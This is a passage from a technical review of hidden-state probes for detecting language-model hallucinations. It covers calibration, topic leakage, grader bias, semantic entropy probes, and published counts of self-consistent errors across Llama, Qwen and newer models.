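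People prefer linear probes partly because they can do little computation of their own, so their success suggests the information is easy to extract from the hidden state. More complex probes also gain little on familiar data. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) compared linear probes with small neural networks on 12 combinations of model and dataset, and the AUROCs never differed by more than 0.01. But Stacey and colleagues found that linear probes can be substantially less robust on new tasks, depending on how they are trained.

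Calibrating a probe requires another set of labelled answers. One can multiply $w\cdot h+b$ by one constant and add a second, choosing both so that the probe's readings match the observed share of right answers. Some probes need little correction, such as the one for the correctness of reasoning in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), which was already calibrated on held-out problems. A correction may not carry over to a setting where errors are more or less common. Suppose half the calibration answers were right, but the model gets 90% right in use. If right and wrong answers each produce the same hidden states as before, the odds of a right answer rise ninefold, and a reading of 40% should become 86%.

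*Grounding Probes* (2026) shows that this can be a practical problem. Its probes are meant to flag answers that a source document doesn't support. Their calibration error reached 0.121 on individual tasks. F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of errors caught, was only about 0.40 at the standard 50% cut-off on text from two models with error rates of about 10%, compared with 0.76 overall.

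The final test of a probe should use topics that were absent from all earlier steps, because a random split of one question set mostly measures how well the probe works on questions like the ones used in those steps.

### What a reading of 40% means

If a group of training answers have nearly identical hidden states and 40% of them are right, the probe minimizes its average loss on that group by predicting a 40% chance of being right. Its prediction is therefore a success rate learned from similar cases. The probe can predict errors from anything encoded in the hidden state that correlates with them, such as the question's topic, just as an insurer can estimate a driver's risk from age and postcode whether or not the driver feels unsafe.

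*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a benchmark that combines easy older questions with questions about events after the model's training data ends. A correctness probe can do well on it just by detecting that a question mentions 2025. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also trained classifiers on the question text alone. On trivia, these had a higher AUROC than the hidden-state probe for five of six models, though they transferred worse to most other question sets.

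Some evidence suggests that probes detect more than the topic. In that study, the questions that some models answered with "I don't know" had even lower probe scores than the ones those models got wrong. Teplica and colleagues blanked out parts of a question, then restored individual hidden states from the original run. The restorations that brought back the model's right answer mostly brought back the probe's confidence too. But for "What is the owner of Google Street View?", restoring the "Google" token raised the probe's confidence and lowered the probability of the right answer, "Google".

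These results suggest that probe readings depend on much of the same processing that produces the answer. They don't show that the model represents doubt as such, or that doubt affects its output. To show an effect, one would have to change the part of the hidden state that the probe uses and see whether the output changes.

### What to train the probe to predict

The same formula can serve several training targets, and papers often describe all of the resulting probes as measuring "uncertainty". For a question about Australia's capital, they make different predictions:

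| Target | Training label | Position | What a doubtful reading predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness of a given answer | Right or wrong | After the answer | "Sydney" is probably wrong. |
| Whether the model will know | Right or wrong, or the share of samples that are right | Before the answer | The model will probably get this question wrong, whatever it says. |
| Spread of the samples | High or low semantic entropy | Before or after the answer | Other samples would probably give different cities. |

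Teplica and colleagues train the second kind of probe. They sample 32 answers per question and train the probe to predict the fraction that are correct, so a question the model gets right 47% of the time has a target of 0.47. This target contains more information than a single right-or-wrong label. For a question with a self-consistent error, the target is zero or close to it.

A probe that reads the hidden state before the model answers gives one score per question, so it can't rank "Canberra" above "Sydney". Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that wrong answers with high scores were often near misses. When they asked a Mistral model for A. A. Milne's year of birth, the score was high but the model answered 1892 instead of 1882. The hidden state may well have reflected that Milne is famous, but the probe had no answer to evaluate. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*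 (2026) found that such a probe can also rely heavily on the difficulty of the question. A probe that reads the hidden state after the answer is better for judging one particular repeated answer.

### Why semantic entropy probes tend to agree with the samples

In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) try to get most of the benefit of semantic entropy without sampling several answers for every new question. For each training question, they generate one answer by greedy decoding and store a hidden state from the last token of either the question or the answer. They then sample ten answers at temperature 1 and calculate their semantic entropy. They use a threshold to divide the questions into high and low entropy, and train a logistic regression to predict the group from the hidden state.

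The threshold splits the entropies into two groups so that the total squared distance between each entropy and its group's average is as small as possible. With entropies of 0, 0, 0.3, 1.2 and 1.6, it would fall between 0.3 and 1.2. This method doesn't require knowing the right answers.

The probes predicted high or low entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, and did only slightly worse when applied before the model had answered. The top of that range may overstate the probes' accuracy, because one biomedical dataset contains many yes/no questions, which have low entropy because few answers are possible. A more convincing test added a passage containing the answer to each trivia question. For a small Llama model, average entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's predictions of high entropy fell too, although it had not been trained on such passages.

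These probes detected errors about as well as correctness probes on familiar questions. On unfamiliar tasks, their AUROC was 2 to 11 percentage points higher, depending on the model and the length of the answers. Kossen and colleagues suggest that the spread of a model's answers is a property of the model, whereas correctness also depends on the outside world and may be harder to read from hidden states.

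But this advantage makes semantic entropy probes a poor choice for finding consistent but doubtful answers. If the model answers "Sydney" ten times, the semantic entropy is zero, so the training label is "low". A perfect semantic entropy probe would therefore predict low uncertainty for every self-consistent error.

If the probe predicts high entropy for a question where ten samples agree, the samples may have missed a rival answer, and drawing another hundred would probably show whether they did. If those all give the same answer too, the probe's entropy prediction was wrong. The high prediction may still reflect a hidden state that resembles those of questions where the model is unsure, but an ordinary prediction error would look the same, so that interpretation needs other evidence.

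A correctness probe can correctly disagree with unanimous samples, because it is trained to label a wrong answer as wrong even when the model repeats it every time. But it may learn to detect spread among the samples instead if most of the errors in its training data are inconsistent. Spread is also easier to read from hidden states. When Orgad and colleagues trained probes to recognise types of behaviour on trivia, the AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for questions with many different answers, but 0.59 to 0.67 for questions where the model mostly repeated one wrong answer. Studies of self-consistent errors should therefore include plenty of them in the probe's training data and report its AUROC separately on unanimous questions.

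### Probing where the answers vary

*Response Uncertainty and Probe Modeling* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) examines how a probe's performance depends on the consistency of a model's outputs. The probes predict facts, such as the year a historical figure died or the location of a place, rather than whether an answer is right.

They used six datasets and six instruction-tuned models with 8 to 72 billion parameters. For each item, they asked the model the same question about 20 times and calculated the variance of its answers. They sorted the items by variance, divided them into overlapping segments, and trained a separate linear probe on each segment. They then compared the average variance in each segment with the probe's performance on held-out items from that segment.

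Probes performed much better where the model's answers were more consistent. For historical figures, the rank correlation between variance and probe performance was between −0.83 and −0.99 across the six models. It was weaker for news headlines, with a weakest value of −0.67. The pattern held for sampling temperatures from 0.1 to 1 and for several prompt wordings.

Neighbouring segments share many items, so these correlations look more reliable than they would with independent groups. The simplest explanation for the correlations is that the training data covered some people better than others. If it rarely mentioned someone, a model will tend to give varying dates, and its hidden states will contain little information about the true one. Wang and colleagues propose, more specifically, that varying answers draw on more entries of the hidden state. For one Llama model, the most important 20%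 of entries were enough to predict dates well when its answers were consistent, but about 40% were needed when they varied.

A probe for facts is therefore least reliable where the outputs vary most. If a model gives five different death years and a probe points to a sixth, that is weak evidence that the model encodes the sixth as correct. A probe that contradicts a consistent answer deserves more attention, but even then the correlation is only limited support for trusting the probe. Most answers in low-variance segments are probably right, so a probe could perform very well on those segments and still fail on the few answers that are consistently wrong.

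The result doesn't carry over directly to correctness probes, which Tan and colleagues found work better on inconsistent errors. Varying answers can therefore make the true fact harder to recover but the error easier to detect.

### Invented entities in long answers

A long answer can mix true and false details, so a single score for the whole text is of limited use. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag individual hallucinated names, dates and citations as the model writes them.

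A Claude model with web search labeled each entity as supported or not. The linear probe applies the logistic formula to every token, using a layer about 95% of the way through the model, and an entity's score is the highest reading among its tokens. Using the highest reading makes sense because only part of an entity may be wrong, such as the last digits in "born in 2002". A version with adapters, which are small sets of extra weights inside the model, was also trained.

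For Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, the AUROCs were:

| Test set | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Trivia | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The linear probe's advantage is less general than it appears from these figures. On trivia with the eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the probe had an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.91 for semantic entropy and 0.94 for token entropy. Semantic entropy was designed for short answers and had to be adapted for long ones, where it did no better than token entropy.

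The linear probe takes almost no extra compute to run because it uses hidden states that the model already computes. Kossen and colleagues estimate that semantic entropy multiplies the compute needed for generation by 5 to 10, because it requires several extra answers. Most of the work for the probe is in preparing its training set, which requires checking entities in about 25,000 responses by web search. Adapters improve detection but change the model, so the probe no longer measures the original model exactly. Obeso and colleagues limited this change by penalising differences between the output distributions of the original and adapted models.

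Probes also make errors. At a cut-off that wrongly flagged 10% of real entities, the linear probe caught 65% of invented ones in long factual answers. If 100 of 1,000 entities were invented, it would catch 65 of them and wrongly flag 90 real ones. When the researchers used probes with adapters to stop the model from answering doubtful questions, they could not meaningfully reduce errors without losing about half of the correct answers.

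The probes also worked on text from other models, with an AUROC typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the model's own text. This is useful in practice, but it complicates the idea that the probes measure the generating model's internal uncertainty. A probe on Llama's hidden states can't measure how uncertain Mistral was while generating text. It must be using Llama's processing of the finished text, and it may do much the same when Llama generated the text itself.

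### How probes fail

Topic leakage can inflate a probe's AUROC. Suppose a model gets 80% of geography questions right and 20% of questions about sports medals, and a test set has equal numbers of both. A probe that detects only the topic has an AUROC of 0.80 on the whole set but 0.50 within each topic, so calculating AUROC separately for each topic exposes the leakage. In *Grounding Probes*, the AUROC fell from 0.894 on pooled data to 0.859 when averaged over tasks.

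Near-copies of a question can also leak between the training and test sets, which can lower a probe's score as well as raise it. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes a dataset of paired examples with opposite labels. A random split often divided pairs between the two sets, and accuracy at one layer fell to 24%, well below chance. Keeping pairs together raised it to 56%. Assigning each group of related questions to one side of the split prevents this leakage. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), doing so changed the AUROC by no more than 0.003, which is good evidence that leakage wasn't responsible for the result.

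**A faulty grader.** A large change in the score under a different grader is a sign of this problem. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) re-tested error detectors after replacing labels based on word overlap with labels from a language model, which agreed better with human judgements. One detector's AUROC fell by as much as 45.9%. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that labels from language models are also biased, because they make detectors based on language models look better than they are.

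Probes can also learn the grader's biases. On long answers, Stacey and colleagues trained one probe on labels from a language model and another on scores from an automatic consistency checker. When evaluated against the checker, the first probe scored −0.08 and the second 0.39. Even a fairly accurate grader can mislabel many correct answers as self-consistent errors. If 950 of 1,000 unanimous answers are right and the grader wrongly rejects 5% of those, it adds about 48 false errors to the 50 real ones. Unanimous answers graded as wrong are therefore worth checking by hand.

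Choosing a probe's layer by its test score can inflate that score. Aiersilan reports the highest AUROC among all layers, measured on test sets of about 80 answers. If 33 layers contained no information and their scores varied independently, the best would still reach about 0.63 on a test set that small. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real inflation is usually lower, and it can't explain Aiersilan's scores of 0.90 and above. It could easily explain a difference of a few points between two methods. A lower score on new questions is a sign that the original score was inflated. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues avoided the problem by setting aside 10,000 trivia questions only for choosing the layer.

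Aiersilan's comparison with sampling has a separate flaw, which the paper acknowledges. The benchmarks supplied the answers, often a right one and a wrong one for the same question. The spread of the model's own samples depends only on the question, so it can't distinguish the right answer from the wrong one. Sampling's AUROC of about 0.5 therefore doesn't measure how well it detects the model's own errors.

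A probe that works well on familiar data can fail on new domains. Stacey and colleagues' middle-layer probe for a Llama model had a prediction-rejection ratio of 0.63 on short answers from familiar datasets, 0.46 on a dataset left out of training, and 0.35 when trained only on different tasks. Answer probability, which needs no training, scored 0.57 throughout. For long answers, the probe's ratio fell from 0.32 to between 0.03 and 0.12. New probes trained on the unfamiliar data worked well, so the hidden states still contained the information, but its relation to correctness had changed.

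Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained probes on trivia. The probes had AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.88 on questions about cities, but only 0.50 to 0.60 on school mathematics problems. A low reading outside the training domain is therefore hard to interpret without some labelled answers from the new domain to check it against.

Changing the prompt can change a probe's verdict. *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2025) trained a probe on hidden states to decide whether a model knew the answer to a multiple-choice question. Adding typos changed 20% to 23% of the probe's verdicts across three models, and adding one worked example changed 37% to 44%. The model's answers sometimes changed too, so not every changed verdict was a probe error. Still, sampling answers with one prompt and running the probe with another can create a disagreement between the two measurements.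 Both should use exactly the same input, including the special tokens. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, a probe performed at chance because the start-of-text token was duplicated, and removing the duplicate changed both the selected layer and the score.

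## Counting how often the measures disagree

Once the samples and the probe readings come from exactly the same prompts, counting disagreements mostly means sorting answers into a table. Choosing what to divide by is harder, because different denominators give very different "disagreement rates" from the same table.

### One table, several rates

Suppose someone asks a model 1,000 questions ten times each, and on 700 of them all ten answers have the same meaning. A grader marks 80 of those 700 answers wrong. A correctness probe then scores one answer per question, and any score below a chosen cut-off counts as doubtful. The probe flags 40 of the 80 wrong answers and 62 of the 620 right ones.

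| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous, probe confident | 558 | 40 | 598 |
| Unanimous, probe doubtful | 62 | 40 | 102 |
| Varied, probe confident | 84 | 36 | 120 |
| Varied, probe doubtful | 36 | 144 | 180 |

The disputed group, where the samples agree but the probe indicates uncertainty, contains 102 answers, which is 15% of the unanimous answers and 10% of all questions. Of these answers, 40 (39%) are wrong. Those 40 errors are half of the unanimous errors, 15% of all the model's errors and 4% of all questions. All of these percentages correctly describe the table, so a claim that "the measures disagree 15% of the time" or that "the probe detects half the consistent mistakes" is hard to interpret without knowing the denominator.

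Of the 102 unanimous answers that the probe flags, 39% are wrong, compared with 11% of all unanimous answers and 7% of those it does not flag. Picking 102 unanimous answers at random would catch about 12 errors, whereas the probe catches 40. The flag is clearly informative, but 62 of the flagged answers are right, so the group as a whole should not be described as errors that the model detects internally.

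Even with 1,000 questions, the group of interest is small, so the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval is about 39% to 61% for the share of unanimous errors that the probe flags, and about 30% to 49% for the share of disputed answers that are wrong.

### Moving the cut-off

The 102 also depends on where one puts the cut-off. Suppose the probe's scores for right and wrong unanimous answers follow two bell curves of equal width, placed so that one cut-off flags 10% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones, as in the table. The probe's AUROC on these answers is then about 0.82. If someone has also calibrated it on unanimous answers, other cut-offs give these results:

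| Flag readings below | Wrong answers flagged (of 80) | Right answers flagged (of 620) | Share of unanimous answers disputed | Share of disputed answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14 | 8 | 3% | 64% |
| 77% | 40 | 62 | 15% | 39% |
| 88% | 58 | 155 | 30% | 27% |
| 95% | 72 | 310 | 55% | 19% |

Every row uses the same model, answers and probe, but the share of unanimous answers on which the measures "disagree" ranges from 3% to 55%. This rate depends on the cut-off as much as on the model, so none of these figures is the true rate.

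The original example uses a cut-off of 77%, so many of its "doubtful" answers have readings that most people would call fairly confident. A cut-off of 50% is easier to interpret. If the probe is calibrated, answers below it are more likely wrong than right. But here it would miss 66 of the 80 errors. With an uncalibrated probe, it is better to fix the share of right answers that will be flagged, say 10%, and report the share of wrong answers caught at that setting. Two studies that do this can be compared even if their probes use different scales.

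The number of unanimous answers also varies, rising with a lower temperature or fewer samples. When Tan and colleagues varied the number of samples from 1 to 15, the count of self-consistent errors fell steeply at first and levelled off after about ten. A study with three samples per question will therefore put many more errors in the top half of the table than a study with fifteen.

The probe also has to measure doubt about the answer. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* describes probes trained to recognise multi-step arithmetic prompts that had been deliberately corrupted with wrong intermediate results. The probes did this with an AUROC above 0.98 on all five models tested. But among the corrupted prompts, they were close to chance at predicting which ones would lead to a wrong final answer. If their flags were used to fill in the table above, nearly every corrupted prompt would count as doubtful,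 including those where the model recovered and answered correctly.

### How many errors are self-consistent

The largest published counts of the unanimous errors come from Tan and colleagues, who require all fifteen samples to match the greedy answer. One self-consistent error in their data is the answer "aluminum" to a question about the lightest widely used structural metal, which is magnesium. Their counts on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, cover nine models from two families:

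| Model | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 1,124 | 23,560 | 5% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 2,884 | 23,838 | 11% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 4,831 | 17,835 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 3,819 | 8,165 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 2,303 | 31,076 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 6,531 | 27,987 | 19% |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 4,837 | 18,475 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 5,100 | 17,963 | 22% |
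| Qwen2.5, 72B | 4,824 | 11,796 | 29% |

Tan and colleagues conclude that self-consistent errors stay stable or even increase with model size. This describes their results on SciQ, a set of science questions, better than those on TriviaQA, where the count rises sharply among the smallest models and then drops somewhat. The count probably starts low because a model with one billion parameters seldom gives the same answer sixteen times, right or wrong, and so has few chances to make a self-consistent error. The share in the last column is the more robust finding because it rises at every step in both model families, reaching almost a third for the largest Llama model.

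Grading mistakes explain little of this. A language model graded the answers, and when the researchers checked 300 of its verdicts by hand, they disagreed with one.

The counts cover only errors, so they don't show what share of unanimous answers is wrong. Nor do they show how many self-consistent errors look doubtful from inside the model. For that, one has to turn to how well the internal measures separate these errors from right answers. These are the AUROCs for the eight-billion-parameter Llama model on SciQ:

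| Method | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Token probability, averaged over the answer | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| P(True) | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Probe trained on TriviaQA | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Probe trained on SciQ | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Probe trained on SciQ, plus a second model | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Both columns use the same number of wrong answers and the same number of right ones, so the probes' lower scores on self-consistent errors aren't due to less training data.

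The 0.46 for semantic entropy looks like a dramatic failure, but the selection guarantees it. A wrong answer with zero entropy can at best tie with a right answer that also has zero entropy, and a tie counts as half. If a share $r$ of the right answers has zero entropy, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{r}{2}$$

The score therefore can't exceed 0.5 and measures only how often the right answers vary. A value of 0.46 would mean that about 92% of the right answers were unanimous. A few of the published scores are slightly above 0.5, probably because the entropy calculation draws its own ten samples and also uses token probabilities. The result doesn't show how well the method works on a natural mixture of errors, most of which aren't self-consistent.

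Selecting for self-consistent errors doesn't force the other methods to fail in the same way. Token probabilities still do badly on these errors, with AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.63 across four models and two question sets. This is expected, since an answer that comes up in every sample usually has a high probability. Most evidence of internal doubt about a repeated answer therefore comes from the probes. In the Llama example, they distinguish the errors from right answers moderately well, and the invented probe's AUROC of 0.82 is realistic.

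### Adding a second model's hidden states

The last row of the AUROC table comes from a method that Tan and colleagues call a cross-model probe. They give the question and the first model's answer to a second model, the verifier, and train another probe on the verifier's hidden states. The final score is a weighted average of the two probes' scores:

$$\text{score} = (1-\lambda)\,s_{\text{original}} + \lambda\,s_{\text{verifier}}$$

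They choose the weight $\lambda$ on validation data. The verifier only has to read the answer once, so the method takes much less computation than sampling from a second model.

Using a second model as a verifier works because different models seldom repeat the same mistake. Of the self-consistent errors that the 7B Qwen model made on SciQ, the 14B Qwen model repeated 29% and the 70B Llama model repeated 16%. On TriviaQA the overlaps were 14% and 5%. With the Llama model as verifier, the AUROC on the 7B model's self-consistent errors rose from 0.83 to 0.88 on SciQ and from 0.87 to 0.95 on TriviaQA. A 3B Qwen verifier added only about 0.01 on either dataset.

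This is the study's most promising result for catching errors, but it has to be left out of a count of how often a model is internally uncertain about answers it repeats. A flag from Llama's hidden states is evidence about what Llama has learned, and Qwen could produce the same wrong answer with no sign of uncertainty in any of its own layers. Larger verifiers also worked best when their part of the score had more weight, which suggests that much of the gain comes from using a model that has learned more.

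### Unanimous errors in newer models

The Llama and Qwen models in those counts date from 2024. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, tested two newer models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, on 100 TriviaQA questions. They got one answer to each question, then drew three more and checked how many matched it. All three matched for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude's eight.

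Those fractions are 44% and 25%, but with so few errors the 95% confidence intervals run from about 14% to 79% and from 3% to 65%. Three matching samples are also a weak test, because a wrong answer with a probability of 70% will appear in all three about a third of the time. So the study confirms that recent models still make unanimous errors on easy trivia, but it gives only a rough idea of how often.

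The hand check of the grading may be the paper's more instructive result. String matching had marked 14 of DeepSeek's answers wrong. Four of them were right, including "Hazell" where the answer key had "James Hazell", and the researchers dropped another question because its answer was in dispute. More than a third of the apparent errors were not clear errors. As models get more accurate, they make fewer real errors, but the answer key has as many faults as before, so those faults account for a growing share of the apparent errors.

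Meyer and colleagues used both models through an API and didn't examine hidden states, but they did ask the models to state their confidence. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.96 for DeepSeek and 0.94 for Claude, compared with 0.77 and 0.79 for agreement between samples. It can evidently contain information that three samples miss, but it is part of the output and doesn't measure the hidden states.

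Ding checked whether confident errors on harder questions recur when different people run the experiment with different prompts. For gpt-4.1 on the GPQA questions, 28% had a confidently wrong answer in every run and 50% had one in at least one run, so a single run would give a figure somewhere in that range. Part of the agreement between runs comes from the position of the answer options, and a few questions appear to be ambiguous or to have the wrong answer in the key.

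Some systems interrupt a model's reasoning at several points, request an interim answer each time, and stop early if those answers agree. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) examines this practice. For one seven-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics problems, two annotators reviewed all 134 cases where the interim answers agreed on something wrong. The model had settled on the wrong value in 33 cases and had not yet converged on any answer in 76. The other 25 were artefacts of the format in which the researchers requested the answer. Early in the reasoning, two wordings of the request got the same answer only 45% of the time, compared with 87% near the end. Agreement among interim answers should therefore be counted separately from agreement among final answers.

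### Certain and wrong, despite a right answer elsewhere

Some repeated errors come from a model that can answer the question. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for cases where a model answers correctly under one prompt and then gives a wrong answer with high certainty under another. Their test has three steps:

1. They ask the question after three worked examples, once with greedy decoding and five times at temperature 0.5. The model counts as knowing the answer only if all six replies match it exactly.
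2. They ask again with a different introduction. One imitates a child who needs help with a school project. Another describes two students, Alice and Bob, who need only half marks to pass a test, and includes deliberate spelling mistakes. They keep the questions that the model now gets wrong.
3. They measure certainty by the probability of the first answer token, by its margin over the runner-up, or by semantic entropy, and keep the wrong answers that exceed a threshold.

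The second step doesn't require an odd prompt. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with instructions to be accurate. A Mistral model that had correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean placed it in the Pacific when prompted for replies "entirely grounded in facts and precision".

In the original study, between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers from the second step were above the certainty threshold. In *HACK*, whose 56 prompts were more natural, the range was 9% to 43%. These are percentages of the errors on questions the model had just answered correctly six times, and such errors are uncommon. Under the natural prompts in *HACK*, the base Mistral model answered about 5% of the known TriviaQA questions incorrectly, and 18% of those errors counted as certain by first-token probability, which is about 1% of the known questions. On Natural Questions, which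 consists of real search queries, the same calculation gives about 4%.

An answer can also count as "certain" at a fairly low probability. Simhi and colleagues set the threshold for certainty at the value that best separates right from wrong answers, using equal numbers of each. For the base Mistral model with the child's prompt, the threshold was a first-token probability of only 0.5, and about 20% of the errors exceeded it. An answer with a probability of 0.5 would come up in all ten samples at temperature 1 about once in 1,000 attempts. The instruction-tuned Mistral model is a better example of certainty in wrong answers, since about 20% of its errors had a probability of 0.9 or more, though post-training tends to raise these probabilities. At 0.9, all ten samples would agree about a third of the time, if the first token determines the answer.

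To test whether these certain errors were just chance results of a noisy score, the researchers compared the ones under the child's prompt with those under the Alice and Bob prompt. They used Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of questions on both lists by the number on at least one. If each prompt produces 100 certain errors and 40 questions are on both lists, the similarity is 40/160, or 25%. With certainty measured by first-token probability, the similarity was between 18% and 36%, compared with 3% to 13% for random sets of errors of the same size.

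So the certain errors aren't noise. It's less clear that they are a distinct phenomenon, which is what Simhi and colleagues argue. A model is usually about as certain of its answer to a question under one prompt as under a similar one, and this alone would make the lists overlap more than random ones.

In these cases the logits and the samples both indicate high confidence, at least by the chosen threshold, so they are not examples of a model repeating an answer to which it assigns low probability. The evidence against the answer comes from the model's output under a different prompt, and neither resampling nor inspecting the logits under the original prompt would reveal it.

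Hidden states may reveal some confident errors that token probabilities miss. In *HACK*, methods based on sampling or cautious prompts did much worse on confident errors than on errors in general, while a simple probe did only slightly worse. Adding more confident errors to the probe's training data improved it slightly. The published version of *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* also includes a probe that, according to Simhi and colleagues, outperforms existing methods on such errors. If a probe replaced token probabilities as the internal measure, some of these errors would therefore move into the group where the measures disagree.

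The hidden states can also sometimes help recover the right answer. The researchers computed the average difference between hidden states for right and wrong answers and added it to parts of the model while it answered. This corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on TriviaQA questions the model had previously answered correctly, and 5% to 7% of the errors on questions it had never got right. The gap supports the idea that the two groups differ, although about four-fifths of the supposedly known answers were still wrong.

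### Earlier evidence on confident contradictions

In a stronger kind of disagreement, the output is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. Liu and colleagues tried to count such cases in 2023. By then, several researchers had begun to describe the gap between outputs and probes as evidence that models lie.

The researchers turned every question into a choice between two answers. They measured the output's confidence as the probability the model gave each option, rescaled so that the two summed to 1. The probe was a linear classifier on the last hidden state. They sorted the results of each measure as confidently right, uncertain or confidently wrong, giving a grid of nine cells. They didn't draw repeated samples, but with only two possible answers, the output probability largely determines how consistent the samples would be.

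Besides "confabulation" and "deception", they named a third class, heterogeneity, in which the output and the probe are each better on different questions. The class matters because a probe with higher average accuracy may still be wrong in a large share of the disagreements. The accuracies were:

| | BoolQ (yes/no questions) | SciQ (science) | CREAK (true/false claims) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, output | 61.8% | 76.1% | 51.1% |
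| GPT2-XL, probe | 62.9% | 78.8% | 63.5% |
| GPT-J, output | 61.8% | 84.1% | 50.4% |
| GPT-J, probe | 62.5% | 88.6% | 71.0% |

On BoolQ and SciQ, the output was right and the probe wrong almost as often as the reverse. A suitably weighted average of the output and the probe raised GPT-J's accuracy on SciQ to 90.5%, which would be impossible if the probe already contained everything the output did. Confident contradictions were rare on both datasets. Only CREAK had a substantial number, and the probe also made many errors there.

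CREAK, the only dataset where confident contradictions were common, is also the one where the outputs were barely more accurate than chance. A model that confidently says "true" or "false" at that accuracy is probably responding to the format of the prompt, with little regard to the claim. Liu and colleagues think a better prompt could change the results, especially on CREAK. The model's outputs on this dataset are therefore the worst guide to what it can do.

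The comparison also favours the probe because the probe is trained on thousands of labelled examples and the model is given none. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT2-XL on right answers, its outputs beat the probe by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but lost by 1.7 on BoolQ. Both models are far weaker than current ones and neither had post-training as an assistant, so the rates are of historical interest. The nine-cell grid is still useful because it separates cases where the probe gives "Sydney" an intermediate probability of being correct from cases where it gives a low one, which a single cut-off would group together.

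### When the answers vary and the probe is confident

The bottom half of the invented table contains 120 questions where the samples differ but the probe is confident. Simhi et al. cite Orgad et al. and Gekhman et al. as evidence that a model can encode the right answer but output a wrong one. If so, a probe might pick out the right answer from samples that look like guesses.

Looking for this requires running the probe on every distinct answer, because a single reading per question can't show how readings differ between answers. If the samples include "Sydney", "Canberra" and "Melbourne", readings of 15%, 90% and 10% would suggest that the hidden states favour Canberra even though the model doesn't consistently output it. Readings of 90% for all three would suggest that the probe is responding to the question rather than the answers, perhaps because the question is about a well-known country.

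Trying several answers also makes it more likely that the probe gives a wrong answer a high reading by chance. If it does so for one wrong answer in ten, and the readings are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one of five wrong answers gets a high reading. A fairer test is to use the probe to select one answer per question and compare the accuracy of those selections with that of the most common answers. Only the improvement over the majority vote counts as knowledge that the pattern of outputs doesn't show.

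Sampling can reveal some of the knowledge that greedy decoding hides. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* studied Qwen and Llama models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters, adding up the probabilities of all tokens that begin the same answer at the point where the model commits to one. In 16% to 47% of the wrong answers from instruction-tuned models, the right answer already had substantial probability, and this share rose with model size. If the right answer has a probability of 30%, ten samples at temperature 1 will include it at least once 97% of the time. It stays hidden only when someone looks at a single answer or samples at a low temperature.

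Simhi and colleagues checked six replies per question, sampled at a temperature of 0.5, for three models. Only 3% to 5% of questions had both right and wrong replies. Around 30% of questions on TriviaQA and more than 60% on Natural Questions had no right reply. *HACK* treats these as questions the model can't answer. Six wrong replies don't prove that, and the researchers corrected the model's answers to a few of these questions by altering its hidden states, which suggests the label is sometimes wrong.

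A probe can sometimes extract an answer that the model fails to output. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) includes a task with about 50 candidate answers. On trials where the model chose the wrong one, a linear probe on the last layer identified the correct candidate 74% of the time, compared with 2% by guessing. This is much stronger evidence than a high reading from a correctness probe, which only rates a given answer. But the trials were selected because the model was wrong, not because its answers varied across samples, so the result could apply equally to wrong answers the model would repeat every time.

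### A rough estimate for repeated errors

None of these studies directly counts how often a model repeats an answer when its hidden states indicate doubt, but Tan and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate. Their eight-billion-parameter Llama model made 4,831 self-consistent errors on TriviaQA, and a probe trained on the same question set separated such errors from right answers with an AUROC of 0.79. If we again assume bell-shaped scores, a cut-off that flags 10% of right answers would flag about 45% of the self-consistent errors. That is roughly 2,200 answers, or about one in ten of the model's errors on that set.

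The estimate falls to about 4% of all errors with a stricter cut-off that flags 2% of right answers, and rises to about 15% with a looser one that flags 25%. These figures apply to one open model from 2024 answering trivia questions. Outside researchers can count unanimous errors in closed models such as Claude Sonnet 5, but they can't access the hidden states that a probe needs.

The estimate also depends on the probe. A probe trained on SciQ had an AUROC of 0.74 on the same TriviaQA errors, and at the 10% cut-off it would flag about 35% of them instead of 45%. The model and its answers are the same in both cases, so the difference can't come from the model's uncertainty.

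## Checking what a disagreeing probe has detected

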